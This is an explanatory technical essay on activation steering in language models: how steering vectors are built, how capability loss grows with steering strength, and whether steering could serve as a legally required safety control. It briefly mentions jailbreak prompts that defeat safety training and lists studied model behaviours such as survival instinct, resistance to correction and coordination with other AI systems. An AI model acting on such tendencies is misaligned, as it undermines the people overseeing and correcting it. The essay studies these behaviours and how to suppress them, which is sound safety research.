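# Performance costs of activation steering and whether it can count as a required safety control

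## What activation steering is, and what it would mean to require it

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering the numbers it computes as it runs. It leaves the user's text and the model's weights, the parameters it learned in training, unchanged. Researchers have used steering to make models flatter their users less, refuse more or fewer requests, and talk about weddings. It needs little computing power, and the operator can adjust its strength. Raising the strength also tends to make the model worse at unrelated tasks, such as arithmetic or following instructions. That loss becomes a public policy question once someone proposes requiring developers to use steering as a safety control, meaning a measure a developer applies to reduce harm from a model.

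### The vector that runs through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes how they work in five steps. First, a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each an ID number. A lookup table turns each ID into a vector, a long list of numbers. The layers of the network then transform that vector one after another, mixing in information from the other tokens. A final component converts the result into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Last, the program picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

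Steering takes place in the third step and depends on the fact that each layer adds its output to the vector it receives instead of replacing that vector. The vector at any depth is therefore the sum of the original vector and everything the earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, which does no processing of its own and carries what each layer writes to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. The vector at a given layer for a given token is an activation. Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the four models steered in *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026), has 32 layers, and each activation holds 4,096 numbers.

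Because every layer passes on information by adding a vector to a running sum, someone outside the model can add a vector too. The later layers process it just as they would a contribution from an earlier layer.

### Where a steering vector comes from

Steering is useful only if the added vector corresponds to something the later layers already respond to. It relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks encode concepts as directions in activation space. The classic example comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands close to "queen". Braun distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis, that some concepts are roughly directions, from a strong version, that all or nearly all of them are. There is good evidence for the weak version, but Braun judges the strong one almost certainly false for transformers, so we can't assume that a given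 behaviour has a usable direction.

The simplest way to make a steering vector uses two prompts. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer and subtracted one set from the other. They made a vector for weddings in much the same way. Adding it at the best layer of GPT-2-XL, a small 2019 model, raised the share of completions containing wedding words from about 2% to over 90%.

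A single pair carries a lot of noise. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, average over hundreds of pairs instead. Each pair contains the same multiple-choice question twice, once ending in the answer letter that shows the target behaviour and once in the letter that shows its opposite. Writing h⁺ and h⁻ for the activations at those two letters, and N for the number of pairs, the steering vector is

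v = (1/N) Σ (h⁺ − h⁻)

Both halves of a pair contain the same question text, so most of what the activations encode about it cancels, and what remains should mainly reflect the behaviour. Building such a vector took under five minutes on one graphics processor. Adding the sycophancy vector led Llama 2 7B Chat to generate a reply calling eating only dessert a great idea, while subtracting it produced advice against the diet. Other methods read the activations from different places or use other statistics to extract the direction, but *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (November 2026) still uses this difference of averages for its own vectors.

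The second common source of directions is a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that learns to rebuild each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is called a feature, and researchers label it by looking at the texts that activate it. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. Researchers don't have to write contrasting examples with this method, but the dictionary may lack the feature they want. *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes its own set of features as incomplete.

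A feature's direction can serve as a steering vector. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) multiplies it by the highest activation seen during training and by a chosen coefficient, then adds the product to the residual stream. Templeton and colleagues instead clamped features, holding each one at a set value whatever the input. When they clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. *AxBench* (2025) compared the two methods and found that clamping did worse on average than addition.

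### The update, worked once

Whatever the source of the vector, the basic operation is

x′ = x + αv

where x is the activation, v the steering vector and α (alpha) the steering strength. A negative α pushes away from the behaviour. Contrastive activation addition applies the same push at every token after the user's prompt.

Suppose activations had three numbers instead of 4,096, and two contrast pairs gave the differences (2, 3, −2) and (0, 1, −2). Their average is v = (1, 2, −2). If the current activation is x = (2, 4, 4) and α is 1, the steered activation is (3, 6, 2). It is (4, 8, 0) if α is 2, and (1, 2, 6) if α is −1.

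α alone is a poor measure of how strong the push is, because activations differ in size between layers and between models. Raj therefore also reports a relative strength, η (eta), which is the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of an activation at that layer. In the example, v has length 3 and x has length 6. If 6 is typical, α = 1 gives η = 0.5.

### Prompts, fine-tuning and filters

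Developers have other ways to change what a model's users see.

| Method | Who can apply it | What it changes | What it leaves unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Anyone who can write to the model; developers and deployers through a system prompt | The input text | The weights |
| Fine-tuning | Whoever holds the weights, or customers of a provider that offers it | The weights | The user's text |
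| Output filter | Whoever controls the channel between model and reader | What reaches the reader | The model and everything it computes |
| Activation steering | Whoever runs the model and has access to its activations | The activations during a run | The stored weights and the prompt |

A legal duty to steer would fall mainly on developers and on those who host open-weight models themselves. A company that rents a model over the internet normally sees only the text going in and out, so it cannot steer the model unless the provider offers a way to do so. Anyone with the weights can also leave out the steering vector or reverse its sign.

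Steering and fine-tuning are more alike than the table suggests. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu et al., 2026) points out that adding αv after a linear layer is the same as changing that layer's bias, the constant vector it adds to every output. A developer could save this change in the weights file and release the modified model. A rule that used the term "activation steering" would then have to specify whether that model still counts as steered. One difference is that the effect of changing a weight matrix varies with the input, while a fixed steering vector adds the same αv for every input.

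Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* that prompting has no explicit setting for the strength of a behaviour. Prompting and steering can also be combined, with mixed results. On questions about corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, Panickssery and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B Chat gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.57 with no intervention, 0.79 with a system prompt, and 0.93 with the prompt and a steering vector together. For refusal, adding a vector to the prompt lowered the score slightly, from 0.95 to 0.92.

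### Why a push in one direction disturbs other work

In the earlier example, steering turned the activation (2, 4, 4) into (3, 6, 2). If a later layer uses the sum of the second and third numbers for some unrelated task, it gets 8 both before and after steering, so nothing changes. Another layer that uses the first number gets 3 instead of 2. Steering disturbs a task unless the direction that task uses is perpendicular to v.

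In a real model, many directions will not be perpendicular. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks can store more features than they have dimensions by giving them directions that are only nearly perpendicular. The features then interfere with each other, so when one is active, others look slightly active too. This does little harm in those networks because few features are active at once and later computation can filter out small amounts of noise. A steering vector is large and present on every token, so its interference is much harder to filter out. The experiments used toy networks, and the researchers were cautious about extending the results to real ones, but language models show similar behaviour. Braun cites a finding that steering towards positive sentiment also made a model refuse fewer harmful requests. Templeton and colleagues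 found a feature that is active when code adds numbers. When they forced it on, the model treated a function that multiplies 1 by 2 as addition and answered 3.

Besides causing interference, steering can push activations too far. Training leaves activations concentrated in certain regions of the space, and the later layers have learned to handle activations from those regions. A small push keeps the activation nearby, but a large one can move it somewhere the rest of the network handles badly. Xu and colleagues illustrate the result with an invented restaurant review: "food food wonderful ??? service 19% ##". These regions can also be curved, so that even a well-chosen straight line leaves them. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) tested this on questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Following the curve gave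 outputs closer to the model's natural ones than steering in a straight line did. Another response is to steer only when needed. Activation capping, for example, acts only when a component falls below a set value.

### How researchers measure the loss

Most steering studies use a handful of measures. MMLU (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2020, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*) has four-option questions in 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law, so guessing scores 25%. GSM8K (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*) contains 8,500 grade-school word problems that take several steps to solve, so one mistake can make the answer wrong. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words.

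Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens at each step. Researchers measure either the steered model's perplexity on ordinary text or a second model's perplexity on what the steered model wrote. A rise can reflect the intended change rather than damage, since a model steered away from insults should predict insulting text less well. Many studies use another language model to judge coherence. In Yang and colleagues' scheme, the judge gives each response two scores of 0, 1 or 2, one for fluency and one for whether it addresses the instruction.

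Capability loss is how many percentage points lower the steered model scores on such tests than the unsteered model. A drop from 60% to 57% is a loss of 3 points. Raj sets limits of 1, 3 and 5 points on capability loss before choosing a steering strength, and for each limit rejects any strength for which the data cannot rule out a larger loss.

An early result shows why both the budget and the scoring method need to be stated. Panickssery and colleagues reported that steering did not significantly affect MMLU performance. They had converted the questions to two options, so guessing would score 0.50, and recorded the average probability of the correct answer, which was 0.63 without steering. It fell to 0.58 when they subtracted the sycophancy vector and to 0.57 when they subtracted the hallucination vector, and a safety-minded developer would steer in these directions. The drop to 0.57 removes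 nearly half of the model's margin over chance. The sample was only 570 questions and small differences may be noise, but on these averages neither setting would fit a 3-point budget.

### Three senses of "required"

A developer might have a steering vector that halves a model's rate of sycophantic answers but lowers its MMLU score by 3 points. Requiring the developer to use it can mean three things, and the 3-point drop matters differently in each.

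A law or code of practice may name steering, or it may impose a duty that a developer cannot in practice meet without it. If it names steering, the rule-makers have already weighed the loss in performance, and the developer can only comply or seek an exemption. If it requires something broader, such as "appropriate measures", the loss in performance bears on what counts as appropriate, and a developer could argue that a system prompt achieves as much with a smaller loss.

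An auditor may expect steering before giving a favourable opinion, even where no law mentions it. To judge the performance loss, the auditor would mainly need evidence that the developer set a limit in advance and that the model stays within it when tested at the layer, direction and strength actually in use. An auditor might reasonably accept a documented loss of 3 points but reject a claimed loss of 1 point from a developer who picked the benchmark after seeing the results.

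After someone has been harmed, a court may find that leaving steering out made the product defective or was negligent. The legal tests vary, but the court starts from a particular injury and has to consider whether steering would have prevented it and how much less useful the safer version would have been to other users. An average loss of 3 points is a poor guide to either question, because the loss may be negligible in conversation and severe in, say, dosage calculations. A patient who receives a wrong dose from a steered model could claim that the developer was at fault for steering it.

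## What theory predicts about the loss as steering gets stronger

A capability-loss budget limits steering strength only if someone knows how the loss grows with strength. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024) derives this relationship mathematically. Under its assumptions, the benefit at first grows roughly in proportion to the strength, while the loss grows with the square of the strength. The loss would therefore be small under weak steering but large under strong steering.

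### A floor for behaviour

The derivation concerns the model's last step, which scores each token by taking the dot product of the final activation and that token's vector. A token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. Steering an earlier layer shifts the final activation, which raises some scores and lowers others.

Wolf and colleagues label each possible answer as aligned or misaligned. The behaviour score B is the probability of an aligned answer minus the probability of a misaligned one, so it runs from −1 to +1. Their theorem puts a floor under it:

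B(r) ≥ tanh(Δλr + arctanh B₀)

- r is the steering strength, which multiplies a vector of length 1 at each steered layer.
- B₀ is the behaviour score without steering.
- λ (lambda) is the distance the final activation moves per unit of r.
- Δ (delta) is the margin: when the final activation moves by one unit, every aligned answer gains at least this much score over every misaligned one.
- tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to +1, and arctanh is its inverse, so the floor equals B₀ when r is 0.

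At strength r, the logit of each aligned answer rises by at least Δλr relative to each misaligned one. This multiplies the odds of an aligned answer by at least e^(Δλr). Converting the odds back into a behaviour score produces the tanh and halves the exponent, so the proof in the appendix ends with Δλr/2, while the theorem in the main text has Δλr. Both versions give a curve of the same shape, but the guaranteed benefit builds up half as fast in the appendix's version.

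### A ceiling on correct answers

For questions unrelated to the target behaviour, Wolf and colleagues assume that steering shifts the scores of the likely answers at random. Some wrong answers gain on the correct one and others lose ground, but the gains have a larger effect because probabilities depend on the exponentials of the scores. If one wrong answer gains 0.5 and another loses 0.5, their weights are multiplied by 1.65 and 0.61, which average 1.13. For small x, the average of e^x and e^(−x) is about 1 + x²/2, which is why the predicted loss grows with the square of the steering strength when steering is weak.

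The resulting ceiling on the probability P of a correct answer is

P(r) ≤ P₀ / [P₀ + (1 − P₀) · k · (1 + cr²)]

Here P₀ is the probability of a correct answer without steering. The curvature c equals λ²σ²β²/2, where σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the random effect on a score. β (beta) varies by question. Some wrong answers gain on the correct answer and others fall back, and β reflects the average gain or the average loss, whichever is smaller. The prefactor k equals a(1 − ε). The theorem covers only the T most likely tokens, and ε (epsilon) is the total probability of the rest. The factor a compares the wrong answers within those T tokens that gain with those that fall back. It is the share of their combined probability held by whichever group has less, so it cannot exceed 0.5.

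With T candidate tokens, the ceiling holds for a given question with probability 1 − 2/T, which is 80% for ten tokens but 50% for a four-option test. When it doesn't hold, steering makes the wrong answers either all more likely or all less likely relative to the correct one, so strong steering makes the model almost certainly wrong or almost certainly right. Averaged over many four-option questions, performance approaches 25%, the same as guessing.

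### An example with invented constants

Suppose P₀ = 0.8, c = 0.1, B₀ = 0 and Δλ = 0.5. These numbers are invented, but c and Δλ lie within the ranges Wolf and colleagues obtained by fitting their curves to data. The table shows the floor with and without the missing half, and the ceiling for an idealised prefactor of 1 and for 0.5, the largest value the proof allows.

| Strength r | Floor on B, as stated | Floor on B, as proved | Ceiling on correct answers, k = 1 | Ceiling on correct answers, k = 0.5 |
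|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 80.0% | 88.9% |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 78.4% | 87.9% |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.46 | 74.1% | 85.1% |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 60.6% | 75.5% |

With the theorem as stated and k = 1, the first unit of strength raises the behaviour floor by 0.46 and lowers the ceiling by 1.6 points. The second unit raises the floor by another 0.30 and lowers the ceiling by more than 4 points, and the next two together raise the floor by 0.20 and lower the ceiling by about 13 points. This pattern is the argument for a range of strengths that improve behaviour with little loss. At a strength of about 1.4, the floor is 0.60 and the ceiling is 3 points below its starting value, so any stronger setting would exceed a 3-point limit on the loss.

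How much a developer gains for a small loss also depends on how the model behaves before steering. Steering weak enough to keep the loss small guarantees very little against the most effective jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat safety training. If a jailbreak obtains a harmful answer 99 times in 100, B₀ is −0.98, where the tanh curve is almost flat. The floor as stated then rises only to −0.95 at r = 1 and −0.86 at r = 2, and it is still −0.29 at r = 4.

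A ceiling on correct answers sets a minimum loss but not a maximum. A model that answered only 50% of questions correctly at r = 1 would still satisfy the 78.4% ceiling. The theorem can therefore show that a steering strength reduces performance too much, but not that the loss is small, because it doesn't ensure that actual performance stays close to the ceiling. With k = 0.5, the ceiling starts above the model's true performance and doesn't drop below 80% until a strength of about 3.2. Below that strength, the theorem doesn't establish any loss.

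### How plausible the assumptions are

Wolf and colleagues tested their assumptions on Llama 2 13B and its chat version, using vectors for harmfulness and racism. They found that the final activation moved roughly in proportion to r while r was small. This cannot continue indefinitely because, as Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) point out in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, transformers rescale the final activation before computing scores. They prove that at very large strengths the scores depend only on the steering vector, not on the user's prompt. Wolf and colleagues also conclude that enough steering yields an aligned answer to any adversarial prompt. That is doubtful for the prompts that need the most steering, because the required strength may lie beyond the range where the activation moves in proportion to r.

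The floor also requires linear separability, which means the shift must favour every aligned answer over every misaligned one. The experimental check was weaker, comparing only the averages of two groups of tokens for three harmful requests per model. Individual tokens can overlap even when the averages are far apart. The researchers also formed the groups from the model's top 40 tokens with and without steering, which makes a separation easy to find. They prove a relaxed version of the result that tolerates a few misplaced tokens if their probability is low, but it holds only up to a maximum strength, because steering may promote those tokens too.

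Separability probably varies between behaviours. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that steering worked better on datasets whose positive and negative activations were further apart, and concluded that steering is unreliable when a behaviour has no coherent direction.

Wolf and colleagues tested the assumption of random effects by recording how steering changed the scores of the ten most likely tokens relative to the correct answer's score. Pooled over many questions, the changes were approximately normally distributed, and their spread grew in proportion to r. This is good evidence that the assumption holds for the average question in those datasets, but pooling could hide consistent damage to one kind of question.

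One reason to expect such damage is that a direction computed from a limited set of contrasting examples may pick up other factors that occur alongside the behaviour, as *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes. If most of the harmful examples concerned chemicals, for instance, the vector might consistently lower the scores of correct chemistry answers. The loss on those questions would then grow in proportion to r even when r is small, so chemists would have no range of r in which the loss was negligible.

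### The curves measured on Llama 2

Wolf and colleagues then measured both curves. The behaviour score, averaged over 100 harmful instructions or 100 racist statements, followed the tanh shape, and a strength of 2.5 was enough to change its sign. The probability of the correct letter on MMLU questions in international law, medical genetics and high-school computer science was highest near r = 0 and fell roughly as a parabola on either side. They judged the loss at 2.5 to be moderate. Performance on a coding test also peaked near zero.

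The fits are stronger evidence for the shape of the curves than for using them to predict results, because the researchers chose the constants to match the data. Fitting gave values of 0.5 to 3 for Δλ, while estimating it directly from the activations gave 0.1 to 0.4. For λσβ, which sets the curvature of the loss, fitting gave 0.33 to 0.66 and direct measurement gave 0.1 to 0.4. Anyone predicting from the direct measurements would have tended to underestimate both the benefit and the loss. The experiments steered the untuned model to be safer and the chat model to be more harmful, whereas a developer using steering as a safety control would usually want to make a chat model safer.

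Taimeskhanov and colleagues reach a similar square law without assuming random effects. They study cross-entropy, the logarithm of perplexity, in a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly. Cross-entropy is then at a minimum, so a small steering step in either direction raises it in proportion to the square of the step. On eleven real language models, cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text formed a U shape around zero steering and levelled off at large strengths. The square law therefore describes only weak steering. It also applies to text as a whole, and a model that is at its best on average text may not be at its best on every task.

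### Leaving the region seen in training

These derivations say little about the other source of damage, large pushes that move activations out of the region seen in training. Xu and colleagues call this region the activation manifold and turn the idea into a formula. They give every activation a validity between 0 and 1, which measures how well the later layers can handle it and declines with distance from the manifold. They model average validity at strength m as

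D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)²/L)^(−p)

where m₀ is the strength at which the steered activation meets the manifold, L sets how far steering can go before validity drops much, and p sets how steeply it then declines. Positive and negative strengths have separate values of all three.

Each test prompt comes with two written answers, one that shows the target behaviour and one its opposite. Preference is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Utility is the log-odds that the model produces either of them. In the theory, utility is a constant times D(m), plus an offset. Preference also contains a term proportional to m times D(m), so as steering gets stronger, it first strengthens the behaviour and then weakens it.

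With the invented constants m₀ = 0, L = 4 and p = 1, validity is 0.8 at m = 1, 0.5 at m = 2 and 0.2 at m = 4. Multiplying by m gives 0.8, 1.0 and 0.8. Raising m from 2 to 4 therefore damages the model's general output and also weakens the behaviour steering was meant to produce. In Wolf and colleagues' theorem, by contrast, the lower bound on the behaviour keeps rising. The two accounts agree when m is near zero, since D(m) is then about 1 − pm²/L and the loss again grows with the square of the strength.

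Xu and colleagues fitted these formulas to Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. For steering vectors, the utility curves had R² values of 0.97 to 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. But the utility formula has eight adjustable constants, so it can fit almost any smooth hump. A harder test is to fit the curve on one set of prompts and use it to predict results on another. In that test, R² for utility was at least 0.96 in 17 of 18 combinations of vector type, dataset and model, and 0.37 in the other. Predictions of preference were less accurate, and one was worse than using the average. The loss curve for a given vector and model seems fairly stable across similar prompts, but someone has to measure it first.

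The good fits don't establish the explanation, because the study used the fall in performance to infer distance from the manifold instead of measuring that distance. The utility measure is also narrow, because it counts a third answer against the model even if that answer is as good as the two written ones. In some settings utility rose slightly under weak steering, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the unsteered activation not being exactly where utility is highest. They also say their work leaves safety-critical content largely unexplored.

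*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* examined the geometry more directly by fitting a curve through Llama 3.1 8B's average activations for each possible answer to simple questions about days, months, letters and ages. For ages, distances along the curve had a correlation of 0.999 with distances between the model's outputs, compared with 0.36 for straight-line distances. Steering in a straight line made probability jump between answers that were not neighbours, and sometimes made an unrelated token more likely than any of the candidates. This is evidence for the manifold account, but the tasks had very short answers and the experiment did not test how a safety vector affects unrelated work.

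Ordinary steering may be strong enough for this to matter. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) reports that a steering vector often needs to be at least as long as the activation (a relative strength η of 1 or more). It proposes using a diffusion model to move the steered activation back towards the manifold.

### One vector, four tasks

All of these theories assume that increasing the strength smoothly moves the model further towards the same behaviour until damage dominates. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector that steers for four different tasks, such as writing with negative sentiment, but only one at each of four strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer for one task but, when added together, steer for a third, unrelated task.

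This doesn't contradict Wolf and colleagues' theorem, which assumes that the shift in the final activation favours aligned answers at the strength in question. Hewitt's vector shows that this assumption can hold at one strength and fail at another, even when the added direction stays the same.

Hewitt's experiment shows that vectors can change their effect in this way, but not how often ordinary vectors do. One could object that Hewitt designed these vectors to behave strangely, and that a vector made by averaging differences between activations would not. Hewitt replies that such averages are no more natural, that trained vectors steer better while preserving quality, and that anyone who wants to exclude them should define "natural" precisely. This reply is fair, though Hewitt also accepts that some directions may be truly linear.

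Ordinary vectors do show a milder version of the problem. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that as strength increases, the probability of most tokens related to the target concept rises, peaks and then falls, and that these tokens peak at different strengths. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, the curve for harmful compliance is smooth partly because it averages 100 requests. The model always chose its most likely token, so its response to each request switched between refusal and compliance at that request's own threshold. A user who sends one request may therefore see an abrupt change even though the developer's chart shows a gradual one.

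For a required safety control, this means that tests at strengths of 1 and 3 are not enough to approve a strength of 2, and that two vectors that pass separately still need to be tested together. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest adapting the strength to each prompt, since the peaks also move between prompts. Developers doing this would have to test the whole range of strengths the system could choose.

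## Experiments that raise the steering strength step by step

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early test of a commercial model at a range of steering strengths. The researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 sparse-autoencoder features, most of them related to social bias or politics. They tested each feature at nine strengths from −20 to 20 and measured accuracy on MMLU and on PubMedQA, a test of biomedical question answering. For all 29 features, MMLU accuracy was highest between −5 and 5, a range the researchers called a "sweet spot", and fell sharply outside it. PubMedQA results were similar.

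The name "sweet spot" is a little generous. The researchers estimated accuracy from only ten sampled answers per question, which made the curves noisy even near zero and could have hidden small losses. Steering inside the range also had unintended effects. Raising a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased measured gender bias by 10% and measured age bias by 13%. Durmus and colleagues' *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (2024) shows how the same feature changed the model's completions of "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, the model offered several endings. At 5, still inside the sweet spot, it gave one ending and added remarks about nursing as a historically female profession, a change a user would notice. At 12, it no longer mentioned the nurse and discussed men in elementary-school teaching instead.

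In *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared four ways of making a steering vector, including contrastive activation addition, on a much smaller model, Gemma 2 2B. They gave every vector a length of 1, added it at layer 12 and raised the multiplier from 0 to 200. With all four methods, scores on MMLU and MMLU-Pro (a harder version with ten options per question) stayed close to normal below a multiplier of 50, fell sharply between 50 and 150, and ended near zero. Guessing would earn 25% on MMLU, so a score near zero suggests that the model had mostly stopped giving usable answers. Wolf and colleagues' theory doesn't account for this, because it predicts that performance levels off at the guessing rate.

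Soo and colleagues used only five MMLU questions from each subject, 285 in all, so a drop of a few points at steering strengths below 50 would have been hard to detect. Perplexity on web text began to rise noticeably at a slightly lower strength, about 40.

Staying below 50 may also mean giving up much of the effect. To find the best scale for each behaviour, the researchers had a language model rate short completions of "I think" for the target behaviour and for coherence, and multiplied the two ratings. For a vector meant to produce expressions of love, the best scale on Gemma 2 2B was 80, well into the range where benchmark scores were falling. The benchmark curves came from three other vectors (anger, Christian evangelism and conspiracy theories), so the love vector may have lowered scores less at 80 than those vectors did.

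### A common unit for strength

A developer can't use a scale of 50 at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B to choose the right setting for another model, and that scale has no fixed relation to Anthropic's factor of 5. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) swept coefficients up to 5,000 on a Gemma model but only up to 500 on a Qwen model, because Qwen's activations were smaller at the layer used. The difference between models can also be modest. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) needed a coefficient of about 20 on Llama 3.1 8B and about 26 on Llama 3.2 3B to add a vector about 15% as long as the activation.

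Relative strength, η, corrects for such differences. To calculate it, Raj first rescales all the behaviour vectors at a layer to the same length m, which is the average of their original lengths. The average length of an unsteered activation at that layer is r. Then

η = |α| · m / r

If m is 3 and r is 60, a coefficient of 2 gives an η of 0.1. In a model whose activations were ten times as long, the same coefficient would give an η of 0.01 and probably have very little effect.

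*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) defines relative strength slightly differently. It scales the added vector to a set fraction of the length of each token's own activation, so every token gets the same relative change. Under Raj's definition, the added vector has a fixed length, so tokens with short activations get a larger relative change than η indicates. Comparing relative strengths across studies therefore requires checking which definition each study used.

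The same value of η can also have different effects at different depths. Raj steered with one behaviour's vector at η = 0.20 and measured the other six behaviours, repeating the test at seven depths in each model. About 42% of the way through the network, the other behaviours' scores changed by about 0.036 on average, compared with between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other six depths. A rule that capped η would therefore be much stricter at some layers than at others.

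### Choosing a strength under a budget

Raj's November 2026 study is the most useful of these experiments for judging steering as a safety control, because it separates choosing a steering strength from testing it. It covers four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Mistral 7B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct) and seven behaviours: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility, survival instinct, preference for immediate reward and willingness to coordinate with other AI systems. The study used a four-step procedure for each model and behaviour.

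1. Build a steering vector at every layer by contrastive activation addition, from between 204 and 900 pairs of examples.
2. Choose a layer. A quick scan tries every layer at α = −1 and α = +1. A finer search then tries nine neighbouring layers at strengths from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5, and keeps the layer with the largest combined effect in both directions. Capability plays no part in this choice.
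3. At that layer, find the strength that changes the behaviour most while keeping within a capability-loss budget of 1, 3 or 5 points. The budget applies to MMLU, to ARC-Challenge (science questions) and to HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage.
4. Freeze the layer and strength, then test both the behaviour and the three benchmarks on new questions. A setting that fails gets no second attempt.

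The rule in the third step is stricter than asking whether the measured loss is below the limit. For every benchmark question, Raj records whether the model was right with steering and without it. A computer then draws a new sample of questions from the originals, allowing repeats, and recalculates the change in accuracy. It does this 10,000 times. The spread of the results gives a 95% confidence interval for the change, and the rule looks at the lower end of that interval, L. A strength α fits a budget ε only if

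minₖ Lₖ(α) ≥ −ε

where k runs over the three benchmarks, so the worst of them decides.

In an invented example, steering lowers MMLU accuracy by 0.8 points, with an interval from a 2.2-point loss to a 0.6-point gain. If the other two benchmarks do better, this strength fits the 3-point budget because a loss of more than 3 points is implausible. It fails the 1-point budget, even though the measured loss is under 1 point, because the true loss could plausibly be as large as 2.2 points. Counting uncertainty against the developer makes sense for a safety claim, because otherwise a developer could pass by testing on too few questions.

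It makes the 1-point budget very hard to meet. With 1,500 questions, steering that made 2% of the answers wrong and corrected another 2% would leave average accuracy unchanged but still narrowly fail.

### How many settings survived the retest

There are 56 cases, one for each combination of four models, seven behaviours and two directions. For each budget, the table shows the number of cases in which at least one steering strength qualified, and the number of chosen settings that then passed both retests.

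| Budget | Cases with a qualifying strength | Passed both retests | Share of qualifying cases | Share of all 56 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 16% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% | 71% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% | 77% |

With a budget of 1 point, the procedure left the model unsteered in 32 of the 56 cases because no tested strength was both useful and within the budget. The weakest strength tested was 0.5, so weaker steering might have met both conditions in some of those cases, though with a smaller effect.

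Of the 24 settings that qualified at a budget of 1 point, 23 still changed the behaviour on new questions, but only 9 stayed within the budget. At 3 points, 48 of the 55 settings kept their behavioural effect, 44 stayed within the budget and 40 did both. Settings generally kept their effect on behaviour more reliably than they stayed within budget. Across the settings chosen at all budgets, steering shifted the probability of the intended answer by an average of 0.125 on the data used for selection and 0.124 on new data.

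The settings that failed the retest at 1 point don't necessarily lower performance by more than 1 point. Raj notes that the low survival rate may partly reflect cautious confidence bounds. Selection also contributes, because a strength that only just qualified may have been lucky in its first sample of questions, and that luck doesn't carry over to the next sample. The retest does show that a developer's original selection data are poor evidence of compliance with a tight limit. An auditor who accepted them at 1 point would have approved 24 settings, 15 of which failed when tested again.

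The models also ranked differently under different budgets. At 1 point, Mistral did best, with 4 of its 5 qualifying settings surviving, while none of Llama 2's three survived. At 3 points, Qwen2.5 did best, with 12 of 14, and Mistral did worst, with 8 of 14. The benchmark that set the limit was often MMLU for Llama 3.1 and often HellaSwag for the other three models, so a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed the limit in many cases.

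Raj picked each layer only for its effect on behaviour, so a different layer might have achieved a similar effect with less loss of performance. The survival rates reflect this way of choosing settings, and searching over layers and strengths together could improve them.

### Arithmetic, perplexity and free-form answers

Raj then tested the settings chosen under the 3-point budget on tasks the budget did not cover. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, fell by an average of 10.24 points. A developer could therefore truthfully say that a model stayed within 3 points on the agreed benchmarks even if its accuracy on maths problems had fallen by 10.

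The test behind this average used only 64 problems, so each answer was worth about 1.6 points. The confidence interval excluded zero loss in only 14 of the 56 cases, so it is unclear whether the other 42 settings did any harm. All the cases shared the same 64 problems, and a different set might have changed the average. Even so, a mean fall of this size is a reason to include multi-step problems in any budget.

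Part of the gap between GSM8K and the protected benchmarks probably comes from the number of tokens steered. Steering in this study begins at the start of the model's answer, so it affects a single letter on MMLU but every token of a worked solution on GSM8K.

Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.63% on average, for example from 10 to about 10.7. The rise closely tracked relative strength (η), with a rank correlation of 0.82, where 1 would mean that a higher η always came with a larger rise. The rank correlation between η and losses on GSM8K math problems was weaker, at 0.57. Relative strength is therefore a useful warning sign, but a poor substitute for testing arithmetic directly.

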